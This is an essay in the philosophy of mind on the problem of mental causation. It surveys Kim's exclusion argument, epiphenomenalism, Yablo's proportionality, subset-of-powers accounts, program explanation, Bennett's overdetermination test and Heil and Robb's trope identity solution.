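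In 1998 Kim also argued against overdetermination. If M and P overdetermined P\*, he said, then M would still have caused P\* if P had been absent, and a physical event would have lacked a physical cause. Block replies with the case of Cain strangling Abel. If Cain had eaten different food for ten years, different molecules would have made up his body, but he could still have strangled Abel. Likewise, if P had been absent, the woman's belief might have had a slightly different physical base, and completeness would still have held. (Karen Bennett later proposed a more careful test for overdetermination.) Exclusion is the premise a nonreductive physicalist should attack, but besides calling it unproved, they need to explain how M and P can both be causes.

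### Reduction by causal role

Kim's own solution is to reduce mental properties to physical ones, though not on Ernest Nagel's model, which philosophers had usually assumed. That model requires laws that connect each mental property with a physical property that always accompanies it. Kim thinks such laws would settle very little, because someone who believed that mind and body run in parallel without affecting each other would also expect to find them.

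Kim calls his model functional reduction. It starts from the functionalist definition of pain as being in some state or other that plays a certain causal role. Scientists can then look for the state that plays this role in human beings. Philosophers traditionally pretend that it is the firing of C-fibres. If it is, we can deduce that Jones is in pain from the fact that his C-fibres are firing, the definition of pain, and what we know about the causes and effects of C-fibre firing. We don't need a further law connecting the firing with pain. We can also explain why C-fibre firing goes with pain and not with an itch.

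The last step is to identify each instance of pain with an instance of whatever plays the role. If Jones is in pain because his C-fibres are firing, his pain is that firing, not a further event. It therefore has all the firing's effects, and there is no separate cause to compete with it. Kim thinks that beliefs and desires can probably be defined by their causal roles as well. If so, the woman's belief moves her arm because the belief is identical to the neural event that does.

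This doesn't require human beings and octopuses to be alike inside. There can be one reduction for human pain, another for octopus pain and a third for the pain of hypothetical Martians. But then there is no single physical property that all creatures in pain share. Kim accepts that pain, as a kind, is as causally varied as the states that realize it. In a 1992 passage that Block quotes, he compares it with jade, which is two different minerals. He says that even if sharp pains at random intervals make human beings anxious, we shouldn't expect them to do the same to Martians whose brains are wired differently. So a general psychology of pain may be no more possible than a general mineralogy of jade.

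Block raises a further difficulty about what the reduction identifies. The sky is blue, but being blue isn't the same property as matching the sky, because if the sky had been green, blue things wouldn't have matched it. Likewise, having some state that plays the role of pain isn't the same property as the state that plays it. On Block's reading, Kim's answer is that words like "pain" and "belief" pick out different physical properties in different creatures, and that these creatures share no mental property beyond those. This gives the woman's belief its effects. But it doesn't show that being a belief about water makes a difference to what creatures do, whatever they are made of, because on this view there is no such shared property.

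### Why felt quality is left out

Pain was only an illustration, because Kim doesn't think that how pain feels can be defined by what it does. His reason is that two people's experiences could be inverted relative to each other. Suppose that, since birth, ripe tomatoes have looked to Bob the way grass looks to Alice, and grass has looked to him the way ripe tomatoes look to her. Both call tomatoes red and pick out the ripe ones equally well. Their experiences play the same causal role but differ in quality, so the quality can't be the role. Kim concedes that the issue may still be open, but he thinks this case assumes less than the more famous one of zombies, creatures physically just like us that have no experiences.

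Some physicalists would say that a felt quality is a neural property even if it has no functional definition. Kim rejects the main arguments for such identities, which appeal to what the identities would explain. If felt qualities are neither functional nor neural properties, the exclusion argument implies that they have no effects.

Kim thinks the loss is limited. The differences between experiences can still matter, since telling red from green has a causal role even if the intrinsic look of red has none. If Bob drives, he needs his experience of a red light to differ from his experience of a green one, but his color inversion won't cause an accident. Kim concludes that physicalism isn't the whole truth but is near enough, which is why he called his book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*.

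Leaving these qualities out is awkward, as Kim's own discussion shows, because pleasure and pain are among the first things philosophers mention when they ask what is good or bad in itself. The view is also in tension with what Kim calls "Alexander's principle", which he had discussed earlier in his career. Yoo's *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* describes it as the principle that a property must have causal powers in order to exist. If that is right, qualities without effects don't exist, so anyone who believes in them has to restrict the principle or give it up.

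### Whether biology and geology would lose their causes

When a volcano erupts and buries a town, the geological properties of the eruption supervene on physical properties, as the woman's beliefs do, and those physical properties seem sufficient to bury the town. If Kim's argument shows that beliefs do nothing, it seems to show that eruptions do nothing either. Philosophers call this the generalization argument. Many of them conclude that something must be wrong with exclusion, since we can be more certain that eruptions destroy towns than that any metaphysical principle is true.

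Block asks where causal powers would go if each level took them from the one above. Mental properties supervene on neural ones, neural properties on biochemical ones, and so on down to the properties physicists study, so the powers would all drain to the bottom level. But physicists haven't established that there is a bottom level, since what now look like elementary particles may have parts, and those parts may have parts. If the levels go on forever, the powers drain away completely and nothing causes anything.

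Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that because it is an open question whether matter has a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Nobody should accept this argument. But we can't answer it by saying that we also can't rule out that the world began five seconds ago. That sceptical hypothesis would undermine all our evidence about cancer, whereas doctors could learn that matter is infinitely divisible and keep all their evidence.

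Kim denied that his argument generalizes, and relied on a distinction between levels and orders that Gozzano (2008) sets out in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*. Kim's levels are levels of objects, with people at one level, cells below them and molecules below cells. A property belongs to the level of the things that have it. Orders are found within a level. Being in pain is a second-order property because it is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role, but the person in pain has both properties. Kim held that supervenience relates properties of the same object, so his argument sets the woman's mental properties against her own neural properties and doesn't transfer her powers to her cells. Similarly, the volcano keeps powers that none of its atoms have.

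This shows that large things can do what their parts can't, but the worry was about different properties of the same thing. Socrates has mental, neural and biochemical properties, and the property of being made of particles arranged in a certain way. These all belong to Socrates, so they are at one level in Kim's sense, and causal powers can still drain from each to the next. Kim acknowledged in 1998 that a problem of exclusion within levels remained.

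Gozzano thinks the distinction is also unstable. The firing of C-fibres is something the fibres do, so it belongs to a lower level than the person's pain. If supervenience never crosses levels, the pain doesn't supervene on the firing and could change while the firing stayed the same, which is hard to believe. If it does cross levels, the generalization argument applies again.

Kim's better answer appeals to identity. Being water just is being made of H₂O molecules, so the two can't be competing causes, and no causal power drains from one to the other. If every biological or geological property is likewise identical to some arrangement of smaller parts, eruptions still have effects, even if matter has no bottom level.

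Block replies that many such properties can be composed in more than one way. Diamond and glass are both rigid, but only diamond is a crystal. If multiple realization prevents pain from being a single physical property, multiple composition should do the same to rigidity. Diamond would then have one kind of rigidity and glass another, although the law of conservation of angular momentum applies to both in the same way. Kim needs a reason to split up a property that features in a perfectly good law, and Block doesn't find one in Kim's work.

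Kim could accept the split, and say that each rigid thing acts through whatever makes that thing rigid. Geology would then keep its causes, because each geological event would be a physical event with the same effects. But beliefs would then be no less efficacious than rigidity, and hardly anyone worries that rigidity does nothing. If instead the rigidity that diamond and glass share has effects of its own, then exclusion is false, and beliefs might have effects of their own too. Either way, the argument gives no reason to think that beliefs are less efficacious than the other properties that scientists study above basic physics. Felt qualities are different if Kim is right that they can't be reduced, because he then can't give the first answer for them.

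### Accepting qualities without effects

Some philosophers have accepted that felt qualities do nothing. Frank Jackson defended this view in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). He thought that when people pull their hands away from a fire, a brain event might cause both the hurt and the movement, even though it seems obvious that they move because burning hurts. Similarly, a fist in a film seems to knock a man's head back, but the projector produces both images and neither affects the other.

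Jackson also answered the argument that pain wouldn't have evolved if it had no effects, since natural selection favours traits that help animals survive. He replied that a polar bear has a heavy coat because it needs a warm one and warm coats are heavy, though the weight itself doesn't help the bear. Feelings could likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.

The hardest objection is that if the painfulness of a burn has no effects, it is unclear how Alice could report it. The painfulness doesn't cause her to say "that hurts", and she would have said the same thing if the burn had felt like nothing, provided her brain had been in the same state. It is also unclear how anyone else could learn about the feeling from what she says.

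An epiphenomenalist can say that a report may be good evidence of something that didn't cause it. In Jackson's example, if one newspaper reports that Tottenham won, you can infer that another does too, even though neither copied the other, because each had a reporter at the match. Similarly, if the same brain event causes both Alice's feeling and her words, the words are a reliable sign of the feeling. To make this inference, we need some reason to believe that such feelings and words go together in other people, and Jackson thought we could get one from our own case.

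David Chalmers, who takes the position seriously without fully committing to it, discussed how we know about our own feelings in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He argued that Alice doesn't know about her pain by detecting its effects, as she might know about a fire from its smoke. She is directly acquainted with it, and having the experience itself justifies her belief. The experience may even be part of the belief, in which case a zombie who said the same words wouldn't believe the same thing.

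This may explain how Alice can know that she is in pain, but it doesn't make her knowledge affect what she says. The zombie would describe its supposed pain in the same words and write the same books about consciousness. Chalmers admits that this is strange but denies that it is incoherent. Jackson eventually gave up epiphenomenalism. He came to think that our knowledge of our sensations must have a causal source, because seeing red or feeling pain can leave a trace in memory only by affecting us.

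## Nonreductive physicalism: the mental property shares in the work of the physical one

A nonreductive physicalist who rejects exclusion has to explain how the woman's belief and its neural realizer can both be responsible for her reach. In an uncontroversial example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe, and both he and his foot hurt her. The foot was enough to cause the pain, but because it is part of Gus, he caused the pain too, and the two causes did not converge by coincidence.

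The exclusion principle also gives the right answer in some cases. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, borrows one from a Ray Bradbury novel. Twelve-year-old Douglas stands in his grandparents' cupola before dawn and gives orders to the town. Windows light up when he points at them, and the courthouse clock booms. Douglas does not cause the boom, because the cogwheels were going to make the clock boom anyway and he is not part of the clock.

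Nonreductive physicalists think the belief is to the brain more as the foot is to Gus than as Douglas is to the clock, but they disagree about what the relation is. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence Exclusion and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, lists several candidates that fall short of identity and says she has long been fond of this kind of response.

### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo proposed one such relation in "Mental Causation" (1992). Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, which makes scarlet a determinate of the determinable red. Anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing could be crimson instead. Yablo suggested that mental properties are related to their physical realizers as red is to scarlet. The woman's neural state would then be one specific way of believing that the glass holds water, and a Martian could have the same belief in a different way.

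Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so reasoning like Kim's would imply that its being red did nothing, even though she was trained to respond to red.

Yablo later described the relation in terms of parts. The Battle of the Bulge is part of the Second World War because it takes up some of the same space and time. He thinks Socrates' drinking the hemlock is, in a different sense, part of his guzzling it, because guzzling is drinking with a further requirement added, though it doesn't take up more space or time. Yablo says that mental states are parts of the physical states that accompany them in this second sense, and that wholes don't preempt their parts.

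This reverses the usual picture, in which neural states occupy a lower, prior level and mental states depend on them. Yablo regards that picture as a metaphor, and he thinks anyone who takes it literally will end up agreeing with Thomas Huxley, who wrote in 1874 that the feeling of volition is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. Some physicalists will be uncomfortable with the reversal, since they wanted the belief to exist because of the brain, and a part doesn't usually exist because of the whole.

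### Causes that fit their effects

If the belief is part of the neural state, the neural state doesn't prevent the belief from being a cause. Yablo also argues that the belief is often the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should be enough for the effect without including much that the effect didn't need.

To make this exact, he uses the notion of screening off that came up with Gus's decision: one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. Something causes an effect only if it meets two conditions:

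1. None of its parts screens it off from the effect.
2. It screens off everything that it is a part of.

If Sophie's target had been red but not scarlet, she would still have pecked. So its being red screens off its being scarlet, and being scarlet fails the first condition. Being coloured is part of being red, but it fails the second condition, because she would have ignored the target if it had been coloured but not red. Being red meets both conditions.

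For similar reasons, the woman's belief is a good candidate for the cause of her reaching for the glass. She would still have reached for it if slightly different neurons had realized the belief, so the neural state includes unnecessary detail. The weaker belief that there is *something* in the glass includes too little, since she could have believed that while thinking it was bleach, and then she wouldn't have reached for it.

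This seems to prove too much. Kim's argument threatened to leave the belief with no causal role, but now the neural state isn't a cause of the reach, which contradicts the completeness of the physical. The blog post *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes a weaker claim, that it is at least preferable to cite the red, from Yablo's stronger claim that it is false that the scarlet caused the peck. The weaker claim lets the neural state remain a cause. But it may only concern which explanation is more informative, and that doesn't establish that the belief is a cause.

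A defender of the stronger claim could say that the neural state was sufficient for the reach without causing it, just as the target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck without causing it. The defender would then have to weaken completeness to the claim that every physical effect with a cause has something physical that was sufficient for it, though the physiologist's evidence arguably never supported more than that.

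Another way to keep both causes is to give them different effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that if a belief leads you to hail a cab, the belief is responsible for your hailing one and its neural realizer is responsible for exactly how you wave. But waving in exactly that way is enough, in the circumstances, to hail a cab. The belief therefore produces the hailing directly, and the neural state also produces it by producing the wave. Supporters of this view reply that the duplication is harmless because the two causal routes aren't independent, so they still need to explain how the routes are connected.

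Proportionality also seems to rule out some genuine mental causes, as Tiehen (2011) argues against Yablo in *Disproportional mental causation*. Suppose an engineer builds an alarm that sounds only when it detects the precise pattern of firing that happens to realize the woman's belief. She looks at the glass, comes to believe that it holds water, and the alarm sounds. We would naturally say that her coming to have the belief set it off. But if different neurons had realized the belief, the alarm would have stayed silent, so the belief fails Yablo's second condition. Tiehen thinks similar cases arise for any account on which mental states compete with their realizers, and takes this to favour accounts on which they don't. Yablo can give up the proportionality rule and still claim that mental states are parts of physical ones, since that claim removes the competition and the rule brings it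 back.

### Whether mental properties are determinables

Douglas Ehring and Eric Funkhouser object that the realizers of a mental property don't differ in the way that shades of red do. Scarlet and crimson things differ in colour, but if different neural states realize the same pain in Alice and Bob, the states may differ in how many cells are firing or which chemicals are involved while the pains are exactly alike. If the neural states were specific ways of being in pain, as shades are specific ways of being red, we would expect the differences between them to be differences in pain. Throbbing pain seems to be a determinate of pain, but the firing of C-fibres doesn't.

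Sara Worley reached a similar conclusion in *Determination and mental causation* (1997). She gave a stricter account of determinates than Yablo's and argued that mental and physical properties don't satisfy it, whether we accept token identity or treat mental states as dispositions. *Crimson brain, red mind* gives further reasons, including that different determinates of one determinable have to be incompatible, as nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over. But it seems that someone could have two realizers of pain at once, if a surgeon had installed an artificial backup for her C-fibres and both were active.

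Jessica Wilson, who has defended Yablo's proposal, replies that other features of determinables keep them from competing with their determinates. Yablo's own examples support her. If a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at things that are both red and round, nobody thinks that a target's being both makes its being red irrelevant, even though being red and round isn't a shade of red.

The critics seem right that neural states aren't literally determinates of mental ones, and Wilson seems right that this needn't matter. But without literal determination, it is harder to say what the proposal is. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that if Yablo loosens the notion of determination enough to avoid the objections, it can no longer compete with existing theories of how the mental is related to the physical. It isn't enough that the neural state guarantees the belief. A scarlet target is also guaranteed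 to have the property of being either scarlet or made of cheese, and nobody would say that property caused Sophie to peck. We still need to know what makes a mental property a genuine part of its realizer.

### A subset of powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Wilson answer that the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of the causal powers of each of its realizers. A property's causal powers are the things it enables its bearer to do in the right circumstances.

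Suppose the woman's neural state has three powers. Power *a* makes a thirsty person reach for the glass, *b* makes a person say "water" when asked what is in it, and *c* produces a certain image on a brain scanner. A Martian whose brain works by hydraulics has a state with powers *a* and *b*, but instead of *c* it has *d*, which raises the pressure in a gauge. The belief that the glass holds water has only the powers that the two states share:

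| Property | Powers |
|---|---|
| The woman's neural state | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| The Martian's hydraulic state | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
| The belief that the glass holds water | {*a*, *b*} |

The belief can't be identical to the neural state or the hydraulic state, because each has a power that the belief lacks. Still, being in either state is enough to have the belief. When the woman reaches, she exercises *a*, which belongs to both the belief and the neural state. Wilson requires this to be a single power on that occasion, not two powers of the same kind, so only one power is exercised, and only once. The account also explains the appeal of proportionality, since *c* belongs to the neural state but played no part in the reach.

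Shoemaker also thinks of determinables as parts of their determinates. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* argues that we can't tell whether this account leads to problematic overdetermination until we examine the metaphysics of causation closely. This seems right. If properties cause things by contributing powers, it is easy to see how a part and a whole could contribute the same power. If properties instead cause things by falling under laws, we would need to ask whether there are laws about {*a*, *b*} as well as {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

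John Heil doubts that {*a*, *b*} is a further property at all. If one witness says that the man who robbed the bank was tall, and another says he was tall and had a beard, the first has described the same man less fully. Likewise, when we say that the woman has a state with powers *a* and *b*, we may only be giving an incomplete description of her neural state. Alyssa Ney has raised related doubts about whether the account keeps mental properties distinct from physical ones. If the objection is right, the belief has effects only because it is nothing other than the neural state.

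A defender can point out that the woman and the Martian share something that explains why both reach for their glasses, and that a psychologist could discover laws about it without knowing anything about neurons or hydraulics. If a property is something that different things can share, and that explains why they behave alike, {*a*, *b*} seems to qualify. Heil's reasoning also applies to the woman's neural state. That state can itself occur with slightly different arrangements of molecules, so {*a*, *b*, *c*} is presumably a subset of the powers of some more detailed state. If a subset of powers is only ever a partial description, her neural state isn't a distinct property either.

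That doesn't refute Heil, who may accept that there are fewer properties than we have words for, but it does put beliefs and neural states in the same position. A defender still shouldn't say that *every* subset of powers is a property, since presumably no science needs {*b*, *c*}. She has to rely on the laws and explanations in which {*a*, *b*} appears, so the case for the mental property is only as strong as the case for those laws.

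Paul Audi's objection starts from the ordinary thought that properties *give* things their powers, as a knife's sharpness gives it the power to cut. If the woman's neural state and her belief both give her the power to reach, she seems to get one power from two sources, and the worry about exclusion returns. If only the neural state does, the belief seems to contribute nothing to her reaching.

Shoemaker could reply that having a property just is having certain powers, so the property isn't a source of those powers. Having the belief would then be part of having the neural state, and there would be no further question about which of them supplied *a*. This is consistent, but it commits him to a controversial view of properties. It also makes the account a poor fit for felt qualities, if Kim is right that how something feels isn't a matter of what it does.

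### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. In their 1990 paper on program explanation, they accept that a property can be relevant to an effect without being efficacious. Suppose a sealed flask of water is heated until it cracks. One molecule, or a small group, hit the glass hard enough to break a bond, yet we say the flask cracked because the water was boiling. The temperature ensured, or nearly ensured, that some molecule would have enough momentum in the right place, though it did not itself act on the glass alongside the molecules.

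Jackson and Pettit compare this with a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although only the electrical processes in the machine produce them. In their terms, the temperature *programs for* the cracking. The woman's belief could program for her reach in the same way. Given what else she wants and believes, her having the belief ensures that her brain is in some state that will produce the movement of her arm.

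Explaining the movement by her belief gives us information that we couldn't get from a description of her neurons. Somebody who knows only which neurons fired knows what moved her arm, but may not know whether it would have moved if others had fired instead. We can tell that it would have if we know about the belief. Similarly, if the molecule that broke the bond had missed, another would soon have cracked the flask.

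The obvious objection is that this is just property epiphenomenalism, since the property of being a belief about water produces nothing. Jackson and Pettit can answer that the belief guarantees that one of the right neural states is present, whereas smoke from a fire is evidence that there was enough heat to melt the wax but doesn't guarantee it. They can also say that beliefs are in the same position as temperature and fragility, which hardly anyone regards as irrelevant to what happens.

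This is a good defence of explaining behaviour by belief and desire. It is compatible with everything Kim says about production, so it can't satisfy anyone who wanted the property of being a belief to help produce the movement. How serious that loss is depends partly on what else is efficacious. If the neural state only ensures that there are suitable events among its molecules, and the same is true at each level below, then her neural properties are no more efficacious than her beliefs. If neural properties are efficacious, Jackson and Pettit need to explain what they have that mental properties lack.

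Another problem also affects functionalists who want mental properties to be efficacious. Suppose that to have a certain mental property just is to be in some state that causes reaching. Saying that the woman reached because she had that property would then be like saying that she reached because she was in a state that causes reaching, which is true but doesn't seem to tell us much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the worry to David Hume's doctrine that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If the property is connected to the reach by definition, the connection can't be causal.

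Davidson answered a similar argument by pointing out that the cause of a fire did cause the fire, even though saying so is uninformative. We can always describe the cause differently, for example as "the lighting of the match". A functionalist can't redescribe the mental property in this way, because there is nothing more to it than its causal role. Someone who only wants program explanations can accept this and say that the realizers produce the effect. Shoemaker can reject Hume's doctrine, since he thinks that having the effects it does is part of any property's nature. A functionalist might also hope to find laws about beliefs that don't follow from their definitions. This seems realistic for a belief about water, whose role involves so many other beliefs and desires that no single piece of behaviour follows from having it.

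### A test for overdetermination

In *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003), Karen Bennett tried to answer the charge of overdetermination without relying on any one account of how the mental and the physical are related. As Aimar explains in *Counterfactuals, Overdetermination and Mental Causation* (2011), Bennett holds that an effect with two sufficient causes is overdetermined only if each cause would have brought it about without the other.

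The two bullets from the firing squad meet this condition. For the woman's belief M, its realizer P and her reach, the corresponding claims are these:

1. If M had occurred without P, she would still have reached.
2. If P had occurred without M, she would still have reached.

Bennett says that the effect is overdetermined only if both claims are non-vacuously true. A conditional is vacuously true if its antecedent is impossible. "If there had been a round square on the table, she would have reached for it" counts as true only because round squares are impossible, so we can't learn anything about her from it.

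The first claim looks true, because if M had occurred without P, another neural state would have realized it. The second is vacuous or false, depending on how much P includes. If P is everything in the woman's brain and body that was relevant to her reach, a physicalist will say that P guarantees M, so P could not occur without M and the claim is vacuous. If P is something smaller, such as the firing of a particular group of neurons, it could occur without M, but only in very different circumstances, for example if a scientist had removed the neurons and kept them alive in a dish. They wouldn't move anyone's arm there, so the claim is false.

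Either way, the physicalist can deny that M and P overdetermine the reach. As the post *Bennett on Non-Reductive Physicalism* emphasizes, a dualist can't give this answer. Dualists usually think P could have occurred without M while everything else physical stayed the same. Given the completeness of the physical, the woman would still have reached, so the second claim is true and not vacuous. A dualist who accepts completeness and thinks M moves her arm therefore has to worry about overdetermination in a way that a physicalist doesn't.

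Chiwook Won objects that overdetermination doesn't require the two conditionals to be true. One might try to show this by giving the victim a bodyguard who can stop one bullet but not two. He would have stopped either bullet if it had come alone, but when both come at once, he can't decide which to stop and does nothing. Each bullet is enough to kill the man, but neither conditional is true. Hallman, defending Bennett, replies that Won assesses the conditionals wrongly. We might insist on holding the bodyguard's actual behaviour fixed when we imagine one bullet without the other, in which case both conditionals are true.

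The physicalist can accept that rule, but she must then apply it to her own case. She can't say that the second claim is false because the neurons might have been in a dish, since that changes the circumstances too. She has to hold the rest of the woman's brain and body fixed. If M supervenes on all of that together, P can't occur without M in those circumstances, and the claim is vacuous. Her answer still works, but it depends entirely on the necessary connection between P and M.

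*Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) argues that Bennett assumes without justification that M is sufficient for its physical effect. It proposes that a mental cause is only necessary for the effect, meaning that the effect wouldn't have occurred without it. This would avoid the exclusion problem if the exclusion principle ruled out only a second *sufficient* cause, a reading the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. But the version in Kim's argument also rules out partial causes, so it excludes this weaker kind of mental causation too.

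Even if Bennett's test works, it doesn't show that M causes anything. The property of being scarlet or made of cheese also passes, because a target can't be scarlet without having it. Bennett accepts that answering the exclusion problem doesn't explain how mental properties have effects. The subset account tries to explain this, and it fits her test well, since nothing could have all the powers in {*a*, *b*, *c*} without having those in {*a*, *b*}. But the more completely the neural state's powers include the belief's, the harder it is to answer Heil's question of why we should count two properties and not one.

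## Heil and Robb: the mental property is the physical property

Heil and David Robb hold that the woman's mental property and the neural property that moves her arm are the same property. This sounds like type identity, which most philosophers in the debate think multiple realizability refuted. Heil and Robb reply that the refutation depends on an ambiguity in the word "property".

### Tropes and types

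Suppose there are two round apples. In one sense they share a property, roundness, but in another sense each has its own, because crushing one apple destroys its roundness and leaves the other's intact. Philosophers call a particular feature of one object, such as this apple's roundness, a trope. The roundness that the apples share is a type, which trope theorists usually take to be a class of similar tropes.

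Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, argues that philosophers expect properties to play three roles, which may not all belong to the same thing. An apple's roundness is expected first to make it true that the apple is round, second to be something other round things have too, and third to give the apple the power to leave a round dent in soft clay. Robb thinks that tropes play the first and third roles, and types play the second.

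He supports this with an example from Keith Campbell. If you burn your hand on a stove today, the stove's temperature today burned you, not its enamel, its temperature yesterday, or temperature in general. A class that includes the temperature of every hot stove that has ever existed isn't located in your kitchen, so it is hard to see how it could burn anyone. If this is right, causes have their effects through tropes.

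Multiple realizability concerns types. The woman and the hydraulic Martian both believe that the glass holds water, and no single physical type covers both of them. Robb accepts this but holds that each creature has its own trope, hers neural and the Martian's hydraulic. The two tropes resemble each other enough to belong to one mental type but not to one physical type. Similarly, the scarlet of a blanket and the crimson of a chair are both red but different shades. The woman therefore has a single trope that belongs to both a mental type and a neural type.

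### How the exclusion problem disappears

Robb states the problem as three claims: mental properties can produce physical effects, only physical properties can produce physical effects, and mental properties are not physical. If "property" means trope throughout, the claims conflict, but multiple realizability gives us no reason to believe the third. If the third claim is about types, multiple realizability supports it, but it no longer conflicts with the other two, which are about tropes.

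This dissolves the problem because there are no longer two causes. Heil and Robb can accept the completeness of the physical, the exclusion principle and the ban on overdetermination exactly as Kim states them. They also don't need separate types of pain for human beings and octopuses, as Kim does, because one type can include both creatures' tropes. Robb calls this a slim advantage, because Kim could also group his types of pain together by their similarity.

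The solution works only if mental tropes are physical tropes. Some philosophers argue that mental features are essentially subjective while physical ones aren't, or that a zombie could have all our physical features and none of our mental ones. These arguments apply to tropes as much as to types. Robb has no general reply and says that an identity theorist must address them one at a time. If any of them succeeds for pain, the exclusion argument applies fully to pain.

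Another objection is that a mental trope seems able to outlast the physical trope it is supposed to be identical to. If one of the woman's neurons dies while she is looking at the glass, she still has her belief, but the complex neural trope she had before is gone. Robb replies that she clearly still has *a* belief of that type, but he doesn't share the intuition that it is the same trope. That seems a fair answer. When we say that someone has kept the same belief for years, a series of closely similar tropes would be enough to make that true.

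### What a predicate needs in order to be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction between tropes and types in this debate back to Heil's *The Nature of True Minds* (1992). Robb based a solution to the exclusion problem on it in 1997, and he and Heil then developed that solution together. In *Mental properties* (2003), they blamed philosophers' expectation of a separate mental property on the principle that a predicate applies truly to an object by naming a property the object shares with everything else the predicate applies to.

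An iceberg, a thick fog and a drunken helmsman are all dangerous to a ship. Each is dangerous because of its own features, and we don't expect all three to share one. The predicate "is dangerous to a ship" is still meaningful, often true, and useful to sailors. None of this requires a property of dangerousness in addition to features such as the hardness of the ice and the drunkenness of the helmsman.

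A defender of the principle could say that dangerousness is a property simply because we can truly ascribe it. Daniel Weiskopf observed in *Functionalism and Properties*, a discussion on the Brains blog, that what you think of the principle depends on what you think properties are for. If a property is whatever a true predicate expresses, the principle is trivial. Heil wants properties to be what causes act through, so he has no reason to expect one for every predicate.

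In *From an Ontological Point of View* (2003), Heil calls this mistake the "Picture Theory", the idea that we can infer the structure of the world from the structure of our language. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the theory encourages us to believe in higher-order properties and then to puzzle over what they do. A wine glass and a clay vase, for example, are both fragile but have different inner structures. On Heil's view, each has its own fragility, and the two are imperfectly similar, but the objects don't share a higher-level property of fragility. He says the same about pain in creatures with different physiologies.

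Heil's later books, including *The Universe As We Find It* (2012), rely heavily on the notion of a truthmaker, which is whatever in the world makes a statement true. The truthmaker for "She believes that the glass holds water" may be a state of her brain, or may at least include a brain state as the part that moves her arm. That doesn't mean we could translate the statement into neuroscience, just as we can't translate "There is a face in the mosaic" into a list of tiles, even though the tiles are enough to make it true. Davidson had also traced the difference between mental and physical to our descriptions, but he denied that events cause things in virtue of their properties. Heil accepts that they do, but denies that mental descriptions pick out additional properties.

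This is also Heil's reply to someone who says that the woman and the Martian must share the property {*a*, *b*} because it explains why both reach for their glasses. He can say that their states are similar and that the similarity explains the behavior. Psychological laws would then be true and worth discovering, because states that differ in other ways are alike in what they make creatures do. Robb (2015), in *Mental Causation and Intelligibility*, therefore treats the subset account as reductionism under another name, at least if each power of the belief is literally one of the powers of the neural state.

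S. C. Gibb objected in 2004 that this combination of views is unstable. Inexact resemblance can fade along a series. Each paint sample on a card may closely resemble the next, although the first is red and the last is yellow. Gibb argued that only a class of *exactly* resembling tropes is unified enough to replace a shared property. But if all beliefs about water were physical and exactly alike, they would form a physical type, and the belief would no longer be multiply realizable. Robb replies that mental types don't need so much unity. Red doesn't have it either but is still a natural class, unlike a list of objects chosen at random.

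Anna-Sofia Maurin and others have asked why the solution needs tropes. On David Armstrong's theory, a universal is a single property that is wholly present in each thing that has it, and it too could be the feature through which a cause acts. Robb concedes that universals of this kind would solve the exclusion problem equally well. That helps the solution, because someone who doubts that tropes exist can still accept its main idea, that causes act through specific features and that psychological words group those features loosely.

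### Whether the trope acts as mental or as physical

Paul Noordhof (1998), and later Cynthia and Graham Macdonald, objected that the trope solution only moves the problem from events to tropes. Davidson said one event was both mental and physical, and his critics asked which of its properties moved Gus's finger. Heil and Robb say one trope is both mental and physical, so we can ask whether it moved the woman's arm by being mental or by being physical. The completeness of the physical seems to favour the second answer.

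Robb thinks this question makes sense about events but not about tropes. The event of stubbing your toe has a painful feel, and we can ask whether that feel made you shout. But the feel doesn't have a further feel of its own, and asking which of its features was responsible treats it as another object with features. If features needed features of their own to cause anything, those would need more, without end. Robb wrote in 1997 that tropes "are causally relevant (or not), period" (quoted in Zhang, *Trope Mental Causation*, 2021).

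He also points out that the question threatens his rivals' views. Suppose the belief is distinct from the neural state but related to it as red is to scarlet, as Yablo proposed. Someone could still ask whether the belief moves the arm in its own right or only because the neural state does. Nonreductive physicalists tend to think this worry is confused. If it is, it is odd to find it compelling when the relation is identity, which is closer than any relation they propose.

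In *Power for the Mental as Such* (2017), Robb responds to the related complaint that his view makes mental properties efficacious but not "as such". The complaint assumes that a property that is both mental and physical has two natures, and that only the physical one causes anything. Robb answers that both natures are just the property itself, which is wholly mental and wholly physical, so whatever involves one involves the other. Despite her earlier criticism, Gibb agreed in the same year that the question about tropes isn't troubling, because properties, unlike objects, don't have properties.

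Zhang argues that we can raise the question without assuming that features have features of their own. A trope might get its powers from the types it belongs to. Black things absorb most of the light that falls on them, but if the laws of nature had been different, exactly similar black things might have reflected it. On this view, a trope has its powers only because a law covers its type. We can then ask whether the relevant law is about neurons or about beliefs, and the law about neurons looks more basic.

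Heil and Robb can avoid this by saying that particular causes are more basic than laws, which only generalize about them. Zhang replies that mental types then have no effects, so the only mental things with effects are those identical to physical things, and the view is reductive. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Heil, who never wanted an irreducible mental cause. Zhang also claims that a psychological explanation would then be the same as the physical one. This is less convincing, because it assumes that two explanations are the same whenever they cite the same causal process. But, as with program explanation, knowing what the woman believed can tell us that her arm would have moved even if other neurons had fired.

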